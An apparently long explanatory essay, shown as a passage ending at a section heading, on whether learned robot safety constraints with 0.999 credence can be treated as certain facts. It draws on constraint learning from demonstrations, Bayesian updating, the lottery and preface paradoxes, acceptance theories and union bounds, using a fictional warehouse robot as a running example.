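# Treating high-confidence learned constraints as certain facts in safety reasoning

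## What does it mean to treat a probable constraint as a certain fact?

Safety reasoning is used to show that a plan or machine will not cause unacceptable harm. Much of it starts from claims that are not certain, such as that a region is free of people, that a pipe will hold its pressure, or that a floor is dry enough to brake on. Often someone judges such a claim very probable and then reasons as though it were certain. Philosophers study this step as rational acceptance. Statisticians encounter it when they certify a system from a finite sample, and aviation and nuclear engineers encounter it when they leave a failure out of an accident analysis.

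As an example, a fictional warehouse robot carries pallets through a building where people also work. Its designers have extracted 200 constraints from records of past driving, each with a 0.999 probability of being true. The robot's route-planning software receives the constraints without their probabilities and treats all 200 as certain. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

A constraint is a statement that a plan or system must respect, such as "stay below 2 m/s in aisle 4". Loosely speaking, such a rule is true if the limit is right, so that a robot moving at just under 2 m/s in aisle 4 can stop before it hits someone. If the safe speed there is 1.5 m/s, the rule is false. The figure 0.999 is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a rough interpretation of credences in terms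 of betting, in which someone with a credence of 0.999 in a claim should be willing to pay up to $99.90 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true.

### Where learned constraints come from

Constraints are hard to write by hand. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) give this as one reason for the growing interest in inferring constraints from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task well and safely. They name autonomous driving and warehouse operations as areas where constraints matter.

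The method infers constraints from the paths an expert didn't take. If a skilled driver takes a pallet the long way round an empty corner, something probably ruled out the shorter path. Zhang and colleagues fit a model of how the robot moves, use it to generate shortcuts that would have scored better than the expert's own path, and train the constraint on those shortcuts as examples of forbidden behaviour. Nobody has to drive into a danger zone to collect the data. But the method relies heavily on the expert, because a shortcut the driver merely overlooked looks the same in the data as one the driver knew to be dangerous.

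Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, point out that infinitely many constraints can often explain the same demonstration. In their simplest illustration, the forbidden region is a single box, and one demonstrated path plus two known safe positions do not determine where the box's upper edges lie. So a learned constraint, meaning one inferred from data or demonstrations, may be wrong even when the data are clean.

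A hard constraint is one that a planner may never violate and that the reasoning treats as certain. These properties are separate, and the mathematics usually expresses only the first. Zhang and colleagues write a hard constraint as the requirement that a function c of the robot's position and action stay at or below zero, with probability 1, at every time step. That probability ranges over starting positions and the robot's choices of action. It describes perfect compliance with c, not whether c is the right function, so a robot can obey a mistaken speed limit with probability 1.

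### Three things to do with a 0.999

The designers could carry the probability through every calculation. Chou and colleagues built a planner that does this. They write that most earlier methods assumed the demonstrations were informative enough for a robot to plan confidently with whatever constraint it learned. One earlier method instead obeyed every constraint consistent with the data, which often leaves no permitted path in a cluttered room. Their method starts with a probability for each possible constraint, rules out those under which the expert could have done better by slightly changing the path, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The planner then looks for an efficient path whose probability of being safe reaches a chosen level. As the robot moves, it updates the probabilities with what it observes about the constraint and plans again.

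Later work has refined the approach. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) represents the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty for each estimate, and uses that uncertainty to compute the exact probability that a path is safe. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) use the remaining uncertainty to choose which demonstration to request next. Their procedure finds points on the plausible boundary where the model's estimates are most uncertain, then requests a demonstration whose start and goal should make the expert pass close to them. It recovered constraints more accurately than randomly chosen demonstrations did, in simulation and on a real robot arm.

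Even these planners treat some things as certain. The 2020 method assigns a probability of exactly zero to any constraint that fails to make the demonstrations look optimal, within a tolerance. If the expert performed poorly, the method could rule out the true constraint. A planner that accounts for uncertainty about 200 constraints must still assume something about the people who supplied the data.

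Another option is acceptance, which means using a claim as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one is certain of it. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the example of a lawyer who accepts her client's innocence in the courtroom while believing, on the evidence, that the client is guilty. She may drop the premise at brunch with friends. On the usual view, people can choose what to accept, including for practical reasons, but cannot choose their beliefs this way. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another, and that accepting it is more than supposing or pretending. The robot's designers might accept the 2 m/s limit when planning night deliveries but not when deciding whether to remove the guard rail beside aisle 4.

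The purpose matters because a doubt that is harmless in one use can be decisive in another. MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, imagines Sam, who must cross a plank to get lunch. Getting across is worth 1 to Sam, staying put is worth −1, a fall into a shallow ditch is worth −1 and a fall into a deep chasm is worth −1000. With a credence of 0.99 in a safe crossing, the expected utility of crossing (the average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is 0.98 over the ditch and −9.01 over the chasm. Sam should therefore cross the ditch but skip lunch at the chasm. If the credence rises to 0.999, the figure attached to the robot's constraints, the expected utility of crossing the chasm becomes −0.001, which is better than −1. But if the fall were twice as bad, at −2000, the expected utility would be −1.001 and Sam should stay put, so a credence of 0.999 is not enough by itself to justify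 crossing.

Someone who accepts a claim therefore has to be ready to withdraw it, and MacFarlane doubts that this saves much effort. To notice that the ditch has become a chasm, Sam must monitor the probabilities and stakes that acceptance was supposed to let him ignore. MacFarlane compares this to a parent beside a teenage driver, who has handed over the wheel but still has to do all the work of driving. The objection has less force against a machine, because designers can write the triggers for withdrawal in advance, for instance "stop relying on the aisle 4 limit after two overrun stops", and a counter needs almost no computation. This does depend on the designers having thought of the right triggers.

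The designers could also set the probability to one and throw the 0.999 away. The standard rule for learning from evidence shows what they would lose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, new evidence E changes the credence in a claim H to

Cr(H given E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E).

If the credence in H is 1, then "H and E" is as probable as E, so their ratio, the new credence in H, is 1 whatever E is. The encyclopedia lists this preservation of full certainty among the standing objections to the rule. Some philosophers respond by amending the rule, but an amended rule can't help a planner that stores only the word "true", because the planner has kept no probability or evidence.

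Suppose the robot overruns its stopping distance in 1% of test stops at just under 2 m/s if the aisle 4 limit is right, and in 90% if the limit is too high. Suppose too that in either case the stops are independent of one another. Each overrun then divides the odds that the limit is right by 90.

| Overruns in a row | Odds that the limit is right | Credence, starting at 0.999 | Credence, starting at 1 |
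| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 999 to 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 1 | 11.1 to 1 | 0.917 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.123 to 1 | 0.110 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.00137 to 1 | 0.0014 | 1 |

A million bad stops would not change a credence of 1, though three are enough to overturn a credence of 0.999. Statisticians have a maxim, Cromwell's rule, that no claim about the world should be given a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains that a probability of 1 corresponds to infinite odds, which no finite amount of ordinary evidence can produce from finite starting odds.

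Acceptance and a probability of one are both forms of promotion, the move from "very probable" to "treated as certain" in later reasoning. They can be hard to tell apart from inside the planner. Clarke argues in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* that to believe something outright is to have a credence of 1 in it, but that credences shift with context. A credence of 1 in this sense lasts only until the context changes. The robot's software may represent a temporary 1 and a permanent 1 identically, so an inspector would have to look elsewhere for a record of the original 0.999 and a mechanism that can restore it.

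### Why designers promote anyway

The most obvious reason to promote probable constraints to certain facts is to reduce computation. Two hundred constraints, each either true or false, allow 2²⁰⁰ combinations, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Promoting them all leaves one. A planner that keeps the probabilities can use independence among the constraints and other regularities to avoid listing every combination, which greatly reduces the work. In general, though, computing a probability from a web of connected claims is NP-hard, so the worst cases are thought to become impractical for any method as the number of claims grows. *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* (Staffel) cites Cooper (1990) for this result and notes that the problem gets easier when many of the claims are already known to be true or false. Promotion makes the problem easier by treating the constraints as known.

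Staffel's example shows how ignoring an unlikely case simplifies a calculation but introduces an error. A tennis match will take place in New York (credence 0.48), Boston (0.48) or Los Angeles (0.04), and the chance of rain is 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The exact chance of rain at the match is 0.772. Someone who rules out Los Angeles can average the other two and get 0.8. The error of 0.028 is the neglected 0.04 multiplied by 0.7, the difference between the simplified answer and the chance of rain in Los Angeles. Neglecting a small probability therefore causes little error when the neglected case resembles the others. In safety work, the case that designers leave out usually differs from the others because it is the one in which somebody gets hurt.

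Staffel's main point is a problem for the computational argument. After ruling out Los Angeles, a careful reasoner has to adjust every other credence to fit, here from 0.48 to 0.5 for each remaining city. This is the same operation as learning from evidence, and in the worst case it takes just as much computation. She concludes that people must use rougher methods, which can leave their opinions inconsistent with one another. *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* replies with a procedure that takes less computation, in which the thinker simplifies the links of influence between claims instead of the claims themselves. The robot's designers have an advantage over a person in conversation because they can do the heavy computation once, before the robot moves. They lose that advantage if the list of accepted constraints has to change from hour to hour.

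Plans also become simpler to state. MacFarlane quotes the philosophers Ross and Schroeder, who note that any act has a vast number of possible consequences, and gives the example of choosing between the underground at 2 euros and 30 minutes and a taxi at 25 euros and 15 minutes. This description leaves out lost tickets, strikes and traffic accidents, and few people could decide anything if they had to consider every such possibility. For the robot, a technician can read "keep below 2 m/s in aisle 4" and a controller can carry it out, whereas a probability distribution over possible speed limits needs another layer of software to turn it into a speed.

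The remaining reasons are social. An inspector with the robot's speed log can check each line against the aisle 4 rule and mark it as a pass or a fail. A promise that each trip has at least a 99 percent chance of being safe is much harder to audit, since a single trip can neither confirm nor refute it. MacFarlane thinks all-or-nothing belief exists to serve this public role. People cannot match their credences with one another, but they can agree on a short list of facts that count as reasons. He describes a PayPal transfer that the company's software blocked. The employee on the telephone could not say why, so MacFarlane could neither answer the objection nor fix the problem, however accurate the software may have been. He is writing about argument between people, not engineering rules, but it seems fair to extend his point to them. A supervisor can discipline a contractor for exceeding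 2 m/s, and the contractor can reply that the log is wrong, but it is hard to see what either would say about a departure from a probability distribution.

### One promotion and two hundred

These reasons all favour promotion as a practice, but they don't settle whether a particular promotion is sound. The plank example shows that this depends partly on what the claim is for and how bad it would be if the claim were false. It also depends on where the 0.999 came from. A certificate learned from data typically involves two separate probabilities, ε that the next case fails and δ that the data weren't representative enough for the certificate to hold.

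The risk can grow when many constraints are promoted to facts. Each of the robot's constraints has a one in a thousand chance of being false, which may well be tolerable for a single constraint. But the planner relies on all 200, and by the union bound, which adds the separate probabilities, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 200 × 0.001, or 20 percent. The robot will also drive down aisle 4 thousands of times, relying on the same limit each time. If the company buys a hundred more robots and copies the list to them, any mistake in that limit will be copied too.

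## Is high probability alone enough to accept a claim?

The warehouse robot's designers could promote constraints by accepting every claim whose probability is above a threshold, such as 0.99. All 200 constraints would pass, since each has a probability of 0.999. Philosophers call the idea behind this rule the Lockean thesis, which Richard Foley named after John Locke. Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* defines it as the view that it is rational to believe a claim outright if and only if it is rational to believe it to a degree above some threshold close to but below 1. Most of this literature is about belief, not acceptance, but it bears on promotion because an outright belief, like a promoted constraint, is used in later reasoning without a probability attached.

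### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented a problem for this rule at a logic meeting in 1959. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, reproduces a version that Kyburg published in 1970, about a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize:

1. Ticket 1 has a 0.999999 probability of losing. If high probability is ever enough for acceptance, it is enough here, so accept "ticket 1 will lose".
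2. The same goes for every other ticket, so accept a million claims of this kind.
3. If two claims are acceptable, so is the claim that both are true. Joining the claims one at a time leads to "every ticket will lose".
4. The rules guarantee a winner, so accept "some ticket will win" too. This contradicts step 3.

The argument needs three principles that each seem plausible on their own: the Lockean thesis, the conjunction principle (anyone who may accept each of two claims may accept both together) and the ban on rationally accepting a contradiction. Douven reports that very few philosophers would give up the ban on contradictions, and that philosophers are far from a consensus on how to respond to the argument.

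Raising the threshold doesn't help, because for any threshold below 1, a lottery can be large enough that each ticket's probability of losing exceeds it. The philosopher Martin Smith gets the same result from 100 fair coin flips, which have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) equally likely sequences. The Lockean thesis allows someone to believe of each sequence that it won't occur, even though one of them must.

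Unlike in a lottery, nothing guarantees that at least one of the robot's 200 constraints is false, so the designers can accept all of them without contradicting themselves. But their software still takes step 3, and the paradox shows that this step can lead from claims that are almost certainly true to one that is certainly false.

### Refusing to combine accepted claims

Kyburg kept the probability threshold for accepting a claim but gave up the conjunction principle, which says that if you accept each of several claims, you must also accept their conjunction. He called insisting on this principle everywhere "conjunctivitis". If beliefs are generally only highly probable, a long conjunction of them may be improbable.

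The drawback is that ordinary deduction becomes unreliable, since someone could accept every premise of an argument, see that the conclusion follows, and still be right not to accept it. This would be a problem for the robot. A route is safe only if all the constraints along it hold, including the speed limit in aisle 4 and the clearance at the loading door, so the planner has to be able to combine them before it can approve the route.

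Makinson keeps conjunction but treats it as "lossy", like compressing a digital image. Each use can lower the probability by no more than a known amount, so a reasoner who starts from very probable premises can use it a limited number of times. The next section works out how fast the loss grows and covers Makinson's own preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in a book and also believes that the book contains a mistake. Makinson also thinks it can be rational to keep a set of beliefs that one knows to be inconsistent, provided that the contradiction appears only when a great many of them are combined and that removing it would be burdensome. This is convincing for a lottery with a million tickets but not for one with a dozen.

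Makinson is more critical of a practice he calls "quick and dirty", which he says has appealed to some computer scientists working on inference. Once a claim passes the threshold, the system treats it as having probability 1 until something overturns it, and combines it freely with everything else. The robot's route planner does this. Makinson grants that a reasoner with no time to calculate needs some shortcut, but he objects that combining claims without limit brings back the lottery paradox, and that it is foolhardy to ignore probabilities when they are available.

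### Accepting only certainties

One could instead raise the threshold to 1. Combining such claims is safe, since any finite number of claims with probability 1 also have probability 1 together. In the lottery, everyone would suspend judgement about every ticket until the draw. Kyburg objected in 1963 that this proposal would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world. The robot's designers would have to drop all 200 constraints, and probably the claim that the brakes work.

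Suspending judgement can also do harm. Makinson imagines watching a friend spend far too much on lottery tickets and saying nothing, in the faint hope that one might win. Someone who believed the tickets would lose would have a reason to speak up.

Several philosophers have tried to keep a threshold below 1 and add an exception for lotteries. Keith Lehrer, for example, required a claim to be more probable than any other claim that counts against it. "Ticket 2 will lose" counts very slightly against "ticket 1 will lose", because it leaves one fewer ticket that could win. The two claims are equally probable, so neither meets the requirement. Igor Douven and Timothy Williamson argue in *Generalizing the lottery paradox* that a broad class of formal repairs is trivial, because they amount to the claim that perfect probability is sufficient for acceptance. Roughly, almost any uncertain claim belongs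 to some set of claims with the structure of a lottery, so an exception that uses only logic and probability is hard to limit to lotteries.

Another way out of the paradox is to use only probabilities instead of talking about belief. In a 10,000-ticket lottery, each ticket has a 0.9999 probability of losing, any two tickets have a 0.9998 probability of both losing, and so on down to 0 for all of them losing. Smith points out in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified* that this is consistent but doesn't show which step of the paradox was wrong. A planner that carries probabilities through every calculation doesn't need to identify that step, but its designers do if they also want a list of rules that an inspector can check.

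### Evidence that is only statistical

If no formula separates good acceptances from bad ones, the kind of evidence might. In a chapter of Douven's collection, Dana Nelkin argues that it is never rational to believe a claim solely because it has a high statistical probability. She believes that she will be in Munich next month, although flights are sometimes cancelled. She holds that this belief is rational but that believing a ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose is not, even though the ticket is more likely to lose than she is to reach Munich.

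Nelkin's reason concerns what happens when a belief proves false. She believes that the British parliament postponed a vote on Brexit, because she read so in several trusted news sources. If the vote took place on time after all, she has to give up part of her grounds, such as the assumption that the reporters knew what had happened. If she believes her lottery ticket will lose and it wins, she has no grounds to give up. The odds were what she thought and did make losing extremely likely, but nothing in her evidence connected her belief to the draw itself.

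Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* develops a similar idea using a computer whose background colour depends on a random number. One value in a million makes the background red, and the rest make it blue. The owner switches the computer on and leaves the room without looking. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random number, walks in and sees a blue screen. The owner's evidence makes blue 99.9999% likely. Bruce's evidence makes blue less likely than that, since people occasionally hallucinate and coloured lights can fool them. Smith nevertheless thinks Bruce is justified in believing the screen is blue, while the owner is justified in believing only that it very probably is.

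Smith distinguishes the two cases because an error by Bruce would need explaining, unlike an error by the owner. He calls Bruce's kind of support "normic". Evidence normically supports a claim if the claim is true in the most normal situations in which the evidence is true, where abnormal situations are those that call for a special explanation. In this paper, normic support is necessary for justified belief. *Justification knowledge and normality* (Littlejohn, 2020) discusses a stronger version that Smith published in 2016, in which normic support is also sufficient.

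Smith's *Four Arguments* adds support that doesn't depend on the conjunction principle. One argument starts from the idea that if a belief is justified, its falsity should be surprising. Suppose you roll a 12-sided, a 10-sided and a 6-sided die and get 11, 7 and 4. The chance of exactly that result was 1 in 720, similar to the chance that one of the robot's constraints is false, but it shouldn't surprise you, because the dice had to land somehow. So you wouldn't have been justified in believing beforehand that this result wouldn't occur.

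Foley worried that views like these lead to scepticism. The evidence that a ticket will lose seems at least as strong as the evidence that the room someone just left still has furniture in it, so anyone who can't believe the first may have to give up the second. Smith replies that "strong" has two meanings here. The ticket's loss may be more probable, but missing furniture would require an explanation, such as a quick burglary. He says the same about a fatal heart attack in an apparently healthy person. Such a heart attack is also rare, but people don't generally regard it as the result of a lottery. McGlynn, in *Justification as 'would-be' knowledge*, argues against Smith's account and defends the older view that whether a belief is justified depends on whether it is likely enough to be true, even in lottery cases.

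One of Smith's examples shows why a safety engineer should hesitate to rely on normic support alone. Fifty dinner guests have all said they will come, and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so. The claim that a given guest will come has normic support, because a guest who says yes and then stays away must have some reason. If several claims each have normic support, so does their conjunction. The claim that all fifty will come therefore has it too, although its probability is about 1 in 200 if the guests are independent. Smith thinks it is worth exploring the view that one may believe this claim anyway. He also describes a less radical hybrid view, which requires both normic support and a high enough probability. On that view, one may not always believe a conjunction, even when one may believe each of its parts.

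In the other example, Bob has one ticket in a 100-ticket community lottery and another in a million-ticket national one. He hears the announcer read out someone else's number in the community draw, and he hasn't yet seen the national draw. Smith says it is reasonable for Bob to throw away the community ticket but not the national one, even though the community ticket may be more likely to win. If announcers misread one winning number in a thousand, the community ticket's chance of winning is about 1 in 100,000, ten times that of the national ticket. This is hard to defend as advice about action when the prizes are equal, since Bob would be throwing away the more valuable ticket.

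### Acceptance relative to a question

Isaac Levi, in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), tied acceptance to the question an inquirer is trying to answer. Ruling out a possible answer gains information but risks error. In the simplest version of Levi's rule, where all the answers are equally informative, the inquirer rules out an answer if its probability is below q/n. Here n is the number of possible answers, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for inquirers more willing to risk error for information.

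In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, an inquirer with q = 0.1 who asks "which ticket will win?" has a cutoff of 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001. Every ticket has a probability of 0.001, so the inquirer rules none of them out. The question "will ticket 1 win?" has only two answers, so the cutoff rises to 0.05. "Yes" has a probability of 0.001, which is below the cutoff, so the inquirer accepts that ticket 1 will lose. A more cautious inquirer with q = 0.001 would have a cutoff of 0.0005 for this question and would accept neither answer.

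The question "Is the aisle 4 limit right?" has the same numbers as the two-answer question, so the designers could accept the limit at q = 0.1 but not at q = 0.001. Levi meant q to express caution about error in inquiry, not how bad an injury would be, but it seems reasonable for designers to lower q when an error could hurt someone.

The rule avoids the paradox because it lets people combine conclusions only within a single question. The designers could ask 200 separate yes-or-no questions and accept 200 answers, but the rule wouldn't allow their planner to combine them. Acceptance therefore depends on how someone phrases a question. This may seem arbitrary, but Lin and Kelly (2012) proved a series of theorems in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox* showing that the opposite requirement, that acceptance stay the same whatever the question, leads to trivial rules.

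Levi also held that accepting a claim removes all doubt about it, which makes the claim difficult to withdraw. An accepted claim has probability 1 relative to everything else a person accepts, and further evidence can't lower that probability. The robot's stored "true" has the same problem. A contradiction among accepted claims is a clear reason to withdraw one of them, but other reasons are harder to state.

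### Requiring the probability to be stable

Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, keeps conjunction and a threshold by asking for more than a high probability. The probability must also stay high when new information arrives. To state this exactly, treat a claim as the set X of possibilities in which it is true. X is stable if

P(X given Y) > 1/2

for every Y that is compatible with X, meaning that Y has a probability above zero and shares at least one possibility with X. A person then accepts the smallest stable set, along with everything that follows from it.

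The 1,000-ticket lottery has 1,000 possible outcomes, one for each ticket that could win. Let X be "ticket 1 will lose", which has a probability of 0.999, and let Y be "ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win". Y is compatible with X, since ticket 2 might win. The probability of X given Y is 0.001/0.002, or 1/2, which is not above 1/2, so X is not stable. The same is true of any claim that rules out k tickets as winners, where k is at least 1. Given that the winner is either one of those k tickets or one particular ticket the claim allows, the claim's probability is 1/(k + 1), which is at most 1/2. Only "some ticket will win", which rules out no tickets, is stable, so the rule does not accept of any ticket that it will lose.

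Suppose instead that the only possibilities are "ticket 1 wins" and "ticket 1 does not win". The claim "either ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win" can then no longer be expressed. Only two sets are compatible with "ticket 1 does not win". Its probability is 1 given that possibility alone and 0.999 given both possibilities together. The claim passes in both cases, so the rule accepts that ticket 1 will lose. Dividing the possibilities differently has changed the result, although the lottery and the odds are the same as before.

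With a finite number of possibilities, an uncertain X is stable only if each possibility inside it is more probable than all those outside it combined. This gives odd results for long lists. Suppose the robot's 200 constraints are independent, and divide the possibilities into every combination of true and false constraints. The probability that all 200 are true is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, which is more than that of all the other combinations together. The rule therefore accepts the whole list, despite an 18 percent chance that it contains an error. It would still accept a list of 692 constraints, but at 693 the probability drops just below 1/2, and because the constraints are interchangeable, the rule then accepts none of them. With a threshold of 0.9 instead of 1/2, this change would happen at 106 constraints.

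Douven and Rott recount that Rott criticised Leitgeb's proposal as too sceptical and argued that a similar theory by Lin and Kelly does much better. They compare the rules by calculating how often a randomly chosen set of probabilities would lead each one to an informative set of beliefs. Lin and Kelly's rule rejects a possibility when it is far less probable than the most probable one. If 1,000 independent constraints each have a probability of 0.999, the probability that all are true is only 0.37, but this is still at least 999 times as probable as any other combination. With a cutoff factor of 100, the rule therefore accepts all 1,000 constraints, even though at least one is probably false. That may be tolerable in a theory of belief, but it would be a bad basis for approving a robot.

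Leitgeb's rule has an advantage over storing a claim as "true" because it keeps the probabilities, which new evidence can change. In the process Mierzewski (2025) studies in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, the probabilities are first updated by the standard rule for learning from evidence, and the stability test then generates a new set of accepted claims. Bad results from test stops can therefore remove the aisle 4 limit from that set.

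Theories other than Leitgeb's also make a claim's acceptability depend on other possibilities. Traditional proposals make it depend only on the claim's own probability. Douven reports that Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proved that no such proposal can work, given very minimal conditions on rationality.

### Frequencies and mechanisms

Suppose the robot has the constraint "drive at full speed in aisle 7 only before 6 a.m.", which is right only if the aisle is free of people until then. In one warehouse, a log of 1,000 mornings shows nobody in the aisle before 6 on 999 of them. In another, a locked gate keeps people out until 6, and engineers estimate a 0.001 chance that it fails on a given morning. In both warehouses, the probability that the aisle will be empty before 6 tomorrow is about 0.999.

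Kyburg's threshold gives the same verdict for both warehouses, and so does Levi's rule if the question is only whether the aisle will be empty. Anyone who accepts only certainties must reject both claims. The difference between the warehouses matters greatly for Nelkin and Smith. If someone is in the gated aisle, the lock broke or somebody had a key, so the designers must give up part of their evidence. Someone in the other aisle is to be expected about once in a thousand mornings, given the log. Still, that person presumably had some reason to be there, so the log is not as purely statistical as a lottery. Smith argues only that how justified a claim is need not, in principle, match how likely it is, and random processes are his clearest case.

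Leitgeb's answer depends on how the designers divide the possibilities. If tomorrow could resemble any one of the 1,000 logged mornings, "the aisle is empty" fails because of the same tie that rules out "ticket 1 will lose". If the possibilities are "the gate holds" and "the gate fails", the claim passes. But the designers could also divide the logged mornings into "empty" and "not empty", and the claim would pass again, so the gate matters only if it gives them a reason to prefer the coarser division.

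Constraints learned from demonstrations rest on an assumption about the demonstrator. When an expert driver goes the long way round an empty corner, the learning method assumes that something ruled out the shortcut. If the constraint turns out to be false, we can re-examine the assumption that the driver knew what he was doing. A constraint based only on counting safe trips gives us no such place to start looking for the error.

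A known mechanism is preferable in practice because designers can put a sensor on the gate and program the robot to slow down when the gate opens early. With only the log, they can monitor only the aisle itself. But knowing the mechanism doesn't make an accident less harmful, and the engineers' 0.001 could be a worse estimate than the one from the log. For safety purposes, Smith's hybrid seems the most sensible of these views, since it requires both an explanation of what would have to go wrong and a sufficiently low chance of it. Designers would still have to work out how much doubt builds up when they combine the constraints that pass.

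## How much doubt does a conclusion inherit from many accepted premises?

In the preface to a 1952 textbook, the mathematician R. L. Wilder thanked his colleagues and added that "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein" were not their fault. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, saw a puzzle in such admissions. Suppose a writer has checked every statement in a new book and believes each of them. Readers found mistakes in earlier books that the writer had checked just as carefully, so the writer also believes that at least one statement in the new book is false. The writer knows these beliefs can't all be true, yet each one seems reasonable.

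Makinson concluded that it is sometimes rational to hold beliefs one knows to be logically incompatible. He tentatively qualified this in 1965, suggesting that each belief may be rational even though the whole collection is not. He admitted that the writer would then have to change some beliefs to make the collection rational, which was perhaps unwelcome. By 2012, he was looking for conditions under which someone may reasonably keep the inconsistent collection. Littlejohn (2024) describes a version in which each friend adds an interesting fact to a visitors' book, and the last friend writes that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. It might be rational for the host to believe every friend, including the last.

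The robot's designers would be in the writer's position if they accepted each constraint and also accepted that at least one was false. With 200 constraints at 0.999 each, they have no reason to accept the second claim. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one constraint is false is about 0.18, and it would take 6,905 constraints for that probability to reach 0.999. Still, 0.18 is about 180 times the probability that any single constraint is false, and the route planner treats it as zero.

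### Adding up the doubts

For two constraints A and B,

P(A or B is false) = P(A is false) + P(B is false) − P(both are false).

The last term can't be negative, so the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the separate chances. Adding further constraints one at a time gives the union bound for n claims whose chances of being false are ε₁ to εₙ:

P(at least one is false) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

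The bound also applies to any conclusion that follows logically from the claims. If "this route is safe" follows from the 200 constraints but is false, at least one of the constraints must be false. The chance that the list contains an error is at most 20 percent, so the chance that the route is unsafe is too.

Yule's *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* names Augustus De Morgan's *Formal Logic* (1847) and George Boole's *Laws of Thought* (1854) as the classical works on limits of this kind. In one of Yule's examples, three groups A, B and C are the same size, 80 percent of the As are Bs, and 75 percent of the As are Cs. At most 20 + 25 percent of the As can fall outside one group or the other, so at least 0.8 + 0.75 − 1, or 55 percent, must be in both. Because the groups are the same size, at least 55 percent of the Bs must then be Cs.

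In the 1960s, philosophers applied the same sum to logical arguments in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with the first proof of this version, in 1966. Adams and Levine showed in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's chance of being false equal to the full sum, or to 1 if the sum exceeds 1. Improving on the union bound therefore requires knowing something about how the errors are related.

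### Three figures for the same list

| How errors in the 200 constraints are related | Chance that at least one is false | Average number false, if any are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No two can occur together | 0.200 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.181 | 1.1 |
| All occur together | 0.001 | 200 |

The designers need only the 200 separate probabilities to use the first figure. The worst case can arise from an ordinary mistake. If there is a 0.2 chance that someone mistyped exactly one line while copying the list, and each line is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each constraint has a 0.001 chance of being false and the chance of an error somewhere is exactly 0.2.

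The second figure, 0.181, is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰. This calculation assumes that the constraints are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true gives the designers no information about the others. That is hard to defend when the constraints come from the same drivers and the same learning method. A weaker assumption is enough to make 0.181 an upper limit: finding earlier constraints on the list true never makes the next one less likely to be true. The mistyped list satisfies neither assumption, because each line that turns out to be correct raises the suspicion about the rest. Assuming independence lowers the worst case by only 0.019.

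The third figure is much lower, but using it requires knowing much more, namely that anything that makes one constraint false makes all of them false. This could be true if the designers calculated every limit from a single measurement of the brakes and nothing except that measurement could be wrong. Because the expected number of false constraints is 0.2 in all three rows of the table, the row with the lowest chance of an error also has the most false constraints when an error occurs.

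Real lists probably fall in between. If the constraints came from ten independent recording sessions, and the 20 constraints from each session were either all true or all false, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.01.

### Arguments with premises to spare

A single trip may rely on only a few of the constraints. If a route's safety follows from 12 of them, the bound for that route is 0.012, and the other 188 don't add to it.

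Some premises matter to an argument only if others are also removed. Suppose the designers accept that the robot's brakes work, the gate is shut, and the scanner detects people. They conclude that the robot won't hit anyone at the loading door, which follows from the brakes working and either of the other two premises. Adams and Levine proved a bound that accounts for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states as a weighted sum of the premises' chances of being false. The weights depend on the minimal groups of premises whose joint removal would break the argument. A premise's weight is one divided by the size of the smallest such group it belongs to, or zero if it belongs to none. The brakes have a weight of 1, and the gate and the scanner have a weight of ½ each. If each premise has a probability of 0.999, the conclusion's chance of being false is at most 0.001 + 0.0005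 + 0.0005 = 0.002, compared with 0.003 from the unweighted sum.

Adams and Levine also consider a telephone survey in which 1,000 people each say they are a Democrat. Each report has a 0.02 chance of being wrong. "All 1,000 are Democrats" follows from the reports but could have probability zero. "More than 900 are Democrats" is much safer, since it is false only if at least 100 reports are wrong. The expected number of wrong reports is 20, so the chance of 100 or more is at most 20/100, or 0.2, however the errors are related.

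The same calculation applies to a warehouse in which nobody gets hurt unless at least ten of the 200 constraints are false. The chance of that many being false is at most 0.2/10, or 0.02. It is about 2 in 100 trillion if the errors are independent, but 0.001 if they all occur together. Errors that occur together are therefore far more dangerous here than independent ones, although they were the best case when the conclusion needed every constraint. Engineers worry about common-cause failures in machines with backup parts for the same reason.

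Adams and Levine call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it looks like pure logic but its strength depends on an assumption of independence. They regard this assumption as an empirical claim, which needs evidence. A safety argument that multiplies 0.001 by 0.001 to get one in a million relies on such a claim, even if every step is valid.

### Conjunction as a lossy rule

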